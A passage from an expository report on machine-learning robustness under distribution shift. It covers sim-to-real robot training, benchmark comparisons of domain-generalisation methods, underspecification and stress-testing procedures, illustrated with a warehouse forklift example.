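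Many other demonstrations are harder to judge. *AGILE* (2026) reports that policies for five tasks worked on real humanoids, but the researchers had no motion-capture system, so they could not measure how accurately the policies performed. *Stay Seated* (2026) shows a humanoid pushing itself around on an office chair and also gives no accuracy figures for the real robot.

Randomisation still seems necessary for some machines. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained without it stayed upright in simulation about as often as policies trained with it, but they caused the real bicycle to vibrate strongly and fall immediately.

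### Mixing simulated and real data

A team with a few real demonstrations can train on them together with simulated ones. If s is the share of simulated examples in each batch, training minimises

loss = s × (loss on simulated data) + (1 − s) × (loss on real data)

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. They had 20 or 50 real demonstrations for each task and generated 1,000 or 10,000 more in "digital cousins", simulated scenes that have the same robot, goal and kinds of object as the real scene but don't match it exactly. They also tried a large existing collection of simulated kitchen tasks.

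Policies trained only on real data succeeded 45% of the time on average. Adding the digital cousins raised this to 81%, and adding the kitchen collection as well raised it to 83%. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Across the other five tasks, the average rose from 52% to 80%.

With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, the best share of simulated data was 99%. Shares of 99.5% and above lowered success from 95% to as little as 60%. An equal split also did worse than 99%, perhaps because the model then trains on each real demonstration about 50 times as often as each simulated one and starts to memorise the real ones. Success on the cup task also fell, to 70%, when the simulated camera's viewpoint did not match the real one.

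The benefit shrinks as real data accumulate. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a target and tested each policy in 20 real trials (*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*).

| Real demonstrations | Successes, real data only | Successes, best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
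| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement possible |

Wei and colleagues found that adding simulated data improved performance up to a point, after which only more real data raised it further. They also found, in simulated versions of the experiment, that inaccurate physics may matter more than unrealistic images.

The policy got worse when the simulated images matched the target environment perfectly. The two environments had different physics, so the same image could require different movements, which amounts to concept shift between the simulator and the target. Once the images matched, the policy could no longer tell which environment it was in. Telling it where each example came from improved its performance. In the chest X-ray experiments of Compton and colleagues, by contrast, recognising the hospital was harmful because the correct diagnosis didn't depend on the hospital.

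The best mixture of real and simulated data differed in other experiments. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), increasing the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 raised one method's real-world success rate from 0.6 to 0.8 on one task and from 0.3 to 0.5 on another. A different method never succeeded on either task at any ratio tested. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 trials on one task, fewer than when it trained on the 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that remaining visual differences limited the mixture. A team should therefore compare several proportions, including simulation only, on its own robot.

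Generative models can reduce these visual differences. *DemoFoundry* (2026) uses a video model to redraw simulated demonstrations realistically. Across three tasks with 30 real trials each, policies trained on 50 redrawn demonstrations per task succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for 50 real ones. With 200 redrawn demonstrations, the success rate was 85.6%. Once the video model is trained, making more redrawn demonstrations needs no human operator, so developers can compensate for slightly lower quality by generating more of them.

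### Learned world models

Conventional simulators calculate movements from equations that programmers wrote. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's sensors will register after each action. A policy can practise inside it by choosing an action, receiving the predicted readings and choosing again. A driving system could practise the same way, using a network that predicts the view ahead after each turn of the wheel.

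Training a robot policy in a learned world model avoids having to model physical contact by hand, such as that between a towel and a table. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compared reinforcement learning in a world model with reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator. On a real robot, the policies trained in the world model did significantly better on three of four tasks. The method needs a reasonably competent starting policy.

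Gains in other real-world tests are uneven. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that predicts both images and touch. Training the π0.5 robot model in it raised the model's average success on four real tasks from 59.1% to 67.5%, or to 70.8% when the world model had been trained further. A weaker policy improved from 11.2% to 19.1% on average but never succeeded at two of the tasks. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), training in simulation raised a real robot's average progress through a bottle-lifting task from 10% to only 25% with one world model and 30% with another.

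World models can also supplement real practice. *WorldSample* (2026) added predicted experience to reinforcement learning on a real robot, and the average success rate over five tasks rose from 56% to 82%. *RoboDream* (2026) added generated demonstrations to 50 real ones. The benefit levelled off at about 200 generated demonstrations, possibly because the recordings they were based on were not varied enough. Like an image generator, a world model is unreliable for anything missing from its training data, such as a forklift skidding on ice.

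### When the ranges are too wide

A policy trained to work under very different conditions may learn movements that are safe in all of them but not good in any. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomisation ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.20 with tuned ranges. The researchers attribute the harm from overly wide ranges to conservative behaviour.

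The Rubik's Cube policy seems to contradict this, since it did better as the ranges grew. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The policy's memory is a likely explanation, because a policy that can infer the current conditions from recent experience doesn't need one compromise for all of them. Widening the ranges gradually may also have helped, since they grew only while the policy was still succeeding.

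Another remedy is to narrow the ranges after the first real trials. *LoopSR* (2024) uses data from a legged robot to build a simulation that resembles the robot's surroundings, then continues training in that simulation. The resulting policy may be less robust if the surroundings change again, so the team should keep testing it under other conditions.

### What simulators omit and what policies exploit

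Randomisation can't vary an effect that the simulator doesn't contain. Few simulators model batteries, for instance. As a battery drains or a robot accelerates hard, the voltage drops and the motors produce less force than they did in simulation. Maddukuri and colleagues write that liquids and soft objects also remain hard to simulate accurately.

Random forces can stand in for some effects missing from the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues used networks with random weights to disturb the simulated hand in unpredictable ways. A team with real recordings can train a network to predict and correct the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues describe researchers who did this for the aerodynamic forces on a fast drone.

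Policies can also exploit a simulator's mistakes, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in simulation. If simulated fingers can sink slightly into a cup, a policy may learn a grip that depends on it. If simulated workers always stop at a painted line, a forklift may learn to drive past them at full speed. These policies will still score highly in simulation, so the team has to check recordings of the simulated runs for such behaviour.

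Penalties for large or abrupt movements rule out some of these tricks. *AGILE* combined these penalties with randomisation after its policies produced movements too aggressive for real motors.

Teams can also check whether policies that score better in simulation perform better in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend calculating the correlation between simulated and real performance across several policies. For the seven block-turning policies that Akkaya and colleagues tested on their modified hand, the average scores imply a correlation of about 0.69. Even so, the policy with manually chosen ranges ranked third in simulation and sixth in reality.

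An easier check is to run the policy in a second simulator before putting it on the robot, as the software in *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) does. Behaviour that relies on one simulator's errors will often fail in another. But both simulators may treat the robot's frame as perfectly rigid or leave out the battery, so the first real trials should be slow and away from people.

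## What large comparisons say about which defences work

Much of the evidence for any one defence comes from the people who invented it. Hundreds of papers introduce a training method, and nearly all of them report that it beats the alternatives. Large comparisons are a better guide because the researchers run the same tests on many methods. However, the five best-known comparisons seem at first to contradict one another.

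### Why papers about a single method mislead

The usual opponent for a new method is ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, which lowers the average error over all training examples. Two specialised objectives also appear often in comparisons:

- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to the groups or domains with the largest errors, so it aims to lower the worst error instead of the average.
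- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, looks for features from which the same final classifier gives the best answers in every training domain.

Suppose a model gets 2% of images wrong in one warehouse and 10% in another. Changing these error rates to 0% and 11% would be an improvement in ordinary training, because the average falls from 6% to 5.5%, but a setback in group DRO, because the worst error rate rises.

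A specialised method's advantage over ordinary training means little if the ordinary model was poorly trained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained the ordinary model with a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and it beat the best published results they could find for specialised methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. On Office-Home, a dataset of images of everyday objects, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 65.5%.

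Tuning on the test domain can create a much larger false gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the coloured digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues had tested IRM, with each domain in turn as the test domain. When they chose settings using only the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used labelled examples from the test domain instead, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains would therefore have reported a gain of about 18 points, even though IRM had no advantage when both were tuned on the training domains.

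The same experiment shows the effect of a favourable dataset, since IRM averages 1.8 points below ordinary training on the other six, even with tuning on the test domain. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) likewise notes that most specialised methods win on toy problems such as the coloured digits but not on realistic data.

### 204 ImageNet models

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added blur or simulated fog. Seven were natural shifts, using unaltered images such as the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

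The comparison measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy on the original test set would predict. On most natural shifts, the robustness methods improved this little or not at all. Success on synthetic tests was also a poor predictor of success on natural ones. Among models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

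More training data helped in some cases. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 percentage points, but one trained on 300 million images collected by Google had −0.23. A different network trained on the same Google collection lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, instead of the usual 8.6. These gains are small for collections hundreds of times the size of ImageNet. The study predates CLIP, which roughly halved the usual loss.

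Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test when developers add a method to a given model. A method can improve effective robustness without improving relative robustness. One example is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. On a test that took the worst result from each group of nearly identical video frames, its effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but its relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. On average, then, adding adversarial training made models less accurate on that test.

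One of their test sets, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker networks scored close to chance on it, but among stronger ones, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A company that builds a test set from its current model's mistakes should therefore expect its next model to improve quickly on that set, but the improvement will be poor evidence of how well the model will work in new warehouses.

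### Art, blur and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed this pessimism about augmentation. They had a stake in augmentation, since three of them had helped develop AugMix and the paper introduced another method, DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered internals.

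"The Many Faces of Robustness" tested methods on four new datasets. ImageNet-R contains art, toys and other renditions of objects. The second dataset has 1,000 naturally blurred photographs. The third has Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. Its training images were taken in North America in 2019, and its test images come from an older camera, earlier years or France. The fourth has photographs of clothing, and its test images differ from the training images in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the clothing is hidden.

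| Training method | ImageNet-R (error) | French shopfronts (error) | Clothing in changed conditions (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 56.7% | 55.1 |
| Style transfer (repainting photographs in artistic styles) | 58.5% | 59.3% | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 55.4% | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 59.1% | 56.3 |

(Average precision is better when higher.)

Using DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error rate on ImageNet-R to 53.2%, more than ten percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with real blur. But no augmentation helped much with images of French shopfronts, where errors were about twice as common as in North America, and two augmentations made the results worse. On images of clothing, the gains were roughly as large as would be expected from the improved accuracy in familiar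 conditions.

The benefit of pretraining varied widely on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled images, lowered the error by only 1.1 percentage points. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowered another network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people post a great deal of art on Instagram, while ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude it. They suspected that the Instagram model had already trained on similar images, and the later experiments on drawings in CLIP's training data support this.

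The two groups disagree more about what to conclude from the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so they accept that augmentation can help with a natural shift. These augmentations change texture, which is largely how art differs from photographs, but they don't change architecture, which is how French shops differ.

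### Ordinary training in DomainBed

Neither of these studies covered methods that use several labelled training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of software and datasets, to test such methods. Its first version had nine training methods and seven image datasets. The researchers held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

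The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains for three ways of choosing the settings. The CORAL method pushes a network's internal features towards the same averages and correlations in every domain.

| Training method | Chosen on familiar domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
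| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expanded the list to fourteen methods in the published version of their study and reached the same conclusion. Some methods scored well below ordinary training on particular datasets. The largest gap was on DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ordinary training 41.2%.

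The averages depended more on how the researchers chose the settings than on which method they used, although most of the difference between the first two columns comes from the coloured digits. A team that reads a claimed improvement of two points should therefore check how the researchers chose their settings before looking at the method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that specialised methods can work. They doubt whether some of the datasets are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggest hospitals and cities as better domains for future tests.

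### Nineteen methods and three shifts

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reported more progress in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, four of simple objects and two of real images (Camelyon17 and iWildCam). They selected training images to create a shortcut, or to make some conditions rare or absent. In the shortcut version of a shapes dataset, for instance, nearly every heart might be red.

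Different methods came out ahead for different shifts:

- Against shortcuts, the best was CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, and keep the rest. It can turn red hearts blue, but it needs training images labelled by colour.
- When some conditions were rare, pretraining on ImageNet did best.
- When some conditions were missing, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentations were the most consistent.

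These rankings are averages, and some results on the real images differed from them. Pretraining was not the best choice for missing conditions on either Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on Camelyon17's tissue images. Gao and colleagues' stain-based recolouring helped on those same images, so the effect of recolouring depends on how it is done.

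The results also depended on the amount of training data and on what the model had to predict. Simple augmentations did poorly with a smaller training set, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped. On the shapes dataset, every method handled missing shapes perfectly when the task was to name the colour, but the methods did poorly with missing colours when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone. They advise starting with pretraining and augmentations that match the expected change, and expecting little from more complicated methods.

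### Several shifts at once

Real deployments often combine shifts. The forklift company's new warehouse may have unfamiliar shelving, and the model's training data may include few visitors and let it use reflective vests as a shortcut. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, by Jeon, Choi and colleagues, compared 26 algorithms on such combinations, using eight datasets, 168 pairs of training and test data, and more than 100,000 models. For 165 of the pairs, the researchers created the shifts by selecting images. The other three pairs, from iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW, had natural shifts.

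The table gives average accuracy. The methods below the first two rows used the same small network, ResNet18, as the first row.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |
| Simple augmentations (average of four) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
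| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Simple augmentations had the best average score of any family of trained methods, except on the natural datasets without pretraining, where they scored below ordinary training of the same network. With pretraining, they led methods designed to generalise from a single domain by half a point on the natural datasets, which is within the margin of error. The best single result on those datasets came from a pretrained vision transformer, a different design of network, with no special augmentation. Pretraining raised the score of every trained method in both kinds of test.

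Jeon and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without further training. The models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but 32.2% on the natural ones. CLIP scored 50% on the tissue images, no better than guessing. One model's accuracy on simple shapes varied by 37 points depending on how the question was worded.

That is weak evidence against using such models as a starting point. CLIP did well on the tissue images once Gao and colleagues had trained it further. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help. A company still has reason to test any off-the-shelf model on its own labelled footage, with several prompts.

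### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement between Wiles and colleagues and DomainBed comes from their different baselines. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method a pretrained network and augmentation on the realistic datasets, so the comparison could not show the benefit of either. Wiles and colleagues used a baseline that lacked both, and most of the improvement they found came from adding one or the other. Both studies found small or inconsistent gains from the specialised objectives they had in common.

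The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of defences. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training had the highest error of the methods listed on both ordinary photographs and renditions, but the smallest gap between the two. It reduced the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points because error on ordinary photographs rose from 7.9% to 25.1%, while error on renditions rose less, from 63.9% to 68.6%.

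The kind of shift matters at least as much. Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped with every shift they tested. But Jeon and colleagues mostly varied attributes such as colour, size and hairstyle within the same few datasets, while Hendrycks and colleagues compared shifts as different as blurring images and using images from France. Results on synthetic tests also carry over to some shifts better than others. Performance on artificial blur predicted performance on real blur, but average performance over many corruptions hardly predicted performance on ImageNetV2.

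Comparisons between defences also depend on how severe the shift is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports tests on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of noise. In one set, the accuracy of ordinary training stayed at 92.6% or above for the first four levels, then fell to 69.6% and 39.6% at the next two. IRM was seven to nine points less accurate at most of the mild levels and slightly more accurate only when both methods were below 25%. Testing at a single mild level would have missed the sharp drop in accuracy, and testing only at a severe level could have favoured IRM even though it was by then too inaccurate to be useful.

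### Comparisons with foundation models

Foundation models, large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, have made some of DomainBed's datasets too easy. In 2020, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for a large CLIP model with an ordinary final layer. That left almost no room for improvement, and the paper's own method scored the same. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within such datasets closely resemble one another, and suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included similar images.

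*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) therefore recommends a different test, in which researchers fine-tune a foundation model on one dataset, or on an unlabelled mixture of several, and then measure its accuracy on shifted data for the same task. This is closer to how the forklift company would use a pretrained network.

*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) makes the opposite case, that specialised methods remain essential. It reports that a medium-sized CLIP model scores 70.3% on five of DomainBed's datasets with no further training, 74.3% with ordinary training and 79.0% with a new method. The 4.7-point gain over ordinary training would be well beyond anything in the original DomainBed results, but it comes from a paper about a single method and needs confirmation from a comparison whose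 organisers tune ordinary training as carefully as the new method.

The closest thing to such a comparison in 2026 covers multimodal models, which combine inputs such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested nine methods under DomainBed's rules and found only marginal gains over ordinary training. It tried each method with the default settings and ten random alternatives. The paper argues that so little tuning handicaps all the methods equally, but complicated methods could suffer more because they usually have more settings to get right.

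Ordinary fine-tuning of a foundation model is not always enough. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compared it with a new method that keeps the foundation model fixed and trains on its features. On every dataset, the new method did significantly better than fine-tuning either the whole model or only its later part, though this result comes from the method's inventors.

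The choice of foundation model may matter more than its size. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tested tissue-image models on altered images. The largest model was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and the correlation between size and robustness ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across datasets. The paper attributes robustness to the variety of the pretraining data and the design of the networks, though comparing finished models can't separate those causes. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives more direct support for variety, because it compares CLIP models trained on collections built for the study. Models trained on more domains did significantly better on an unseen domain.

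### Which defences helped, and where

The ratings below also take in the experiments with robots, simulators and generated images, which the five comparisons did not cover.

| Defence | Where it helped | Where it did not | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data from more settings | Robots in new rooms and homes | A simulated grasping task; chest X-rays when a second hospital introduced a shortcut | Fairly strong, from controlled experiments on a few tasks |
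| Broad pretraining | Most rare or missing conditions; art, when the collection contained art | Art, when the collection excluded it; some tests on tissue and wildlife images | Strong on average, weak for predicting one new domain |
| Simple augmentation | Art, real blur, and corruptions that resemble the alterations | French shopfronts; ImageNetV2; natural datasets without pretraining | Strong for changes in appearance |
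| Augmentation designed for the shift | New wildlife cameras, microphones and hospitals | Changes that nobody anticipated | Moderate: large gains on few datasets |
| Learned or generated images | Shortcuts in simple datasets; under-represented patients | Tasks with suitable real images to retrieve; conditions the generator never met | Moderate |
| Randomised simulation | Locating objects, walking, handling a block | Physics missing from the simulator; ranges that are too wide | Moderate: many demonstrations, few large trials |
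| Group DRO and IRM | Coloured digits, for IRM tuned on the test domain | Most realistic image datasets, on average | Strong evidence that average gains are small or absent |
| Vision-language models without further training | Simple shapes and portraits | Tissue, wildlife and satellite images | Strong for models up to 2024, uncertain for newer ones |

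## Stress tests that change lighting, viewpoint and other conditions

Large comparisons rank methods by their average results, but a team releases one particular trained model. The forklift company may have filmed in many warehouses, altered its footage and started from a good pretrained network, and still not know whether its model will detect a worker in a dim aisle. The company can't learn this from an ordinary test set or from the results of other models trained the same way. It has to change the conditions deliberately and measure how its own model performs.

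### Models with equal test scores

A number called the random seed determines a model's random starting values and how its training examples are shuffled. Developers tend to treat the seed as unimportant, because models trained with different seeds usually have almost the same accuracy on an ordinary test set.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domains. They showed that these models can behave very differently when conditions change. The team can't use the test score to choose between them, so arbitrary choices determine which one it gets.

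In the cows and camels example, the background was the more accurate cue in the training data, so every retrained model would rely on it and fail at the zoo. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. It would be underspecification if both cues were right 95% of the time, because a model could then follow either one and score 95%. Depending on the random seed, training might produce a model that goes by shape and scores 95% at the zoo, or one that goes by background and scores 50%.

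The experiment to detect underspecification is simple:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the seed or some other choice that should not matter.
2. Check that the resulting models have about the same accuracy on ordinary test data.
3. Run the same stress tests on all of them and compare the spread of the results.

D'Amour and colleagues did this with production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In all four areas, they found that stress-test results depended on choices that left ordinary accuracy unchanged, so models that had looked equivalent got different scores. Some models that differed only in their random seed had learned different shortcuts.

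A stress-test result therefore applies to one trained model. If the forklift company retrains its model every month, it has to repeat the tests every month, even if it changes nothing else. It could also train five versions and keep the one that scores highest under altered conditions. It would then need to test that version under different altered conditions for the final measurement, because the highest of five scores is partly luck.

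### How to set up the test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups within an ordinary test set, for example by reporting worst-group accuracy. A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ in a chosen way. A contrastive test alters individual examples and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. The procedure below combines shifted and contrastive tests.

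1. Choose the factors. The shift list already ranks them. For the forklift they might be light, a smeared lens, a displaced camera and people's posture.
2. Set the severities from measurements in the field. The company can leave light meters in several warehouses for a month and measure how far cameras have moved since installation.
3. Run the unchanged case. Use the same clips, or the same tasks and starting positions, as in the altered tests.
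4. Change one factor at a time, from mild to severe. If accuracy falls, the team knows which change caused it and at what level.
5. Combine the factors that are likely to occur together.
6. Compare every result with the unchanged case, and report each factor separately.

The second step could produce a scale like this one (the numbers are invented):

| Level | Light in the aisle | Reason for the level |
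|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 300 lux | Typical daytime reading |
| Mild | 150 lux | Ordinary winter afternoon |
| Moderate | 60 lux | Darkest 5% of readings |
| Severe | 20 lux | Lowest reading, with a lamp broken |
| Beyond the record | 10 lux | Half the lowest reading |

A team needs to measure the light in the aisles to tell whether a bad test result matters. A model that fails at 10 lux may be acceptable if no aisle gets that dark, but a failure at 60 lux would affect one reading in twenty. Testing one level just beyond the worst recorded conditions shows whether performance drops sharply there.

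Testing the same clips in both conditions lets the team compare results clip by clip, which gives more information than comparing two averages. Suppose the model is right on 950 of 1,000 clips in normal light and 900 in dim light. It may have lost 50 clips and gained none, or lost 90 and gained 40. The second pattern suggests its answers are unstable, and the team should watch the 90 clips to see what they have in common.

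### Seven changes to a robot's tasks

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to robot arms. It built on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate, and tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Most of the models succeeded on more than 85% of the unchanged tasks, and five succeeded on more than 95%.

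The researchers changed seven factors. The last column of the table averages the fall in success over the ten models, in percentage points.

| Factor | What changed | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Main camera up to twice as far away, moved 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2° to 10° | 62 |
| Robot's starting position | Joint positions shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians) | 60 |
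| Image noise | Fog and four kinds of blur, each at five strengths | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects added, or the target object moved | 30 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | Reworded, so that a plate might become a "flat surface used for holding food" | 25 |
| Background | New textures for the walls, table or floor | 23 |

The averages conceal large differences between models:

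| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting position | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

The last three models have nearly equal scores on the unchanged tasks. Under changed light, π0 does best of the three and UniVLA worst, while from new starting positions their order is reversed. A team choosing among them by the ordinary test would have no idea which was suited to its own workplace. (These models differ in design as well as in arbitrary choices, so underspecification is not the only cause.)

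π0's published score under camera changes should be treated with caution because a rerun scored much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces another robot model, lists both results. The rerun scored 61.0% under camera changes, compared with 13.8% in the final version of LIBERO-Plus, and 40.8% from new starting positions, compared with 6.0%. It scored slightly lower than the original on the unchanged tasks. Differences in the trained copy or in the test software could explain the gap. Either way, one copy's failure is not enough reason for a team to reject that type of model.

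The severity of the test changes also limits how well the results apply to a real robot. Fei and colleagues chose their ranges to cover many possible changes, not to match measurements from a particular site. A camera bolted to a frame may shift by a degree or two, far less than the 75° movement around the table in the tests. The low camera scores matter most to someone who wants to install the same model on differently built robots.

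### Why a model passes

A good result can be as misleading as a bad one if the team doesn't know what produced it. Fei and colleagues ran follow-up tests on three surprisingly good results.

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only 11 points under changed light. It has a main camera that views the whole scene and another on the robot's wrist, which is so close to the objects that changes in light affect its view less. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera lost 27 points, and three models that never had one lost between 50 and 72. The researchers also replaced camera images with black frames to test how much each camera mattered. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so the models did rely on the images. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time.

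Much of the robustness to light therefore came from the wrist camera, though the fall to 43% shows that these models also used the main view. The wrist camera also explains part of the camera results, since the test moved only the main camera. A team whose wrist camera could get dirty or come loose would need to test that separately.

Several models also coped well when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the scene, which suggested that they had learned to recognise the target. But success dropped sharply when the target was in a different place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually was.

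OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when the researchers reworded its instructions. To test whether it understood them, they gave it a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on one group of tasks, which involve picking out an object, and fell substantially only on the group of long tasks. They then named a different object from the same scene, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recordings they examined, the robot carried out the original task.

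This resembles the shortcut that Xing and colleagues found, in which the camera position identified the task and the robot arm ignored its instructions. Rewording the instruction can't reveal such a shortcut, because the right action stays the same. The team needs a test in which a changed instruction requires a different action. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a later comparison of six robot models, leaves the LIBERO-Plus language score out of its robustness average and relies mainly on a separate language test.

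The forklift company can run similar checks. If its model still brakes correctly in dim light, the company could remove the reflective vests from the same clips. If the model then fails, it was detecting vests. The company could also remove the person and leave everything else unchanged. The right answer would then be "clear", but a model that relies on the surroundings will still brake.

### Combined changes

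Conditions that are harmless separately, such as a dark afternoon and a smeared lens, may be dangerous together. Testing every combination is impractical. Seven factors at five severities give 35 single changes and 525 combinations of two factors. If all seven can vary at once, and each can also stay unchanged, there are 279,936 conditions. A team can start with the pairs that its shift list suggests will occur together.

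To judge the result, the team needs to know what success rate to expect if the two changes don't interact. Suppose the forklift model detects people at these rates (again invented):

| Light | Clean lens | Smeared lens |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 96% | 90% |
| 60 lux | 91% | 70% |

Dim light alone reduces success to 91/96 of its normal level. If dim light had the same proportional effect with a smeared lens, the success rate under both conditions would be 90% × 91/96, or about 85%. The measured rate is 70%, so each change makes the other more harmful.

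Fei and colleagues use a related measure. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They divide each rate by the sum of all four, so that the results p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ add up to 1, and calculate

gap = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

This is the covariance of the two changes among successful trials. Because the four shares add up to 1, it simplifies to

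gap = p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

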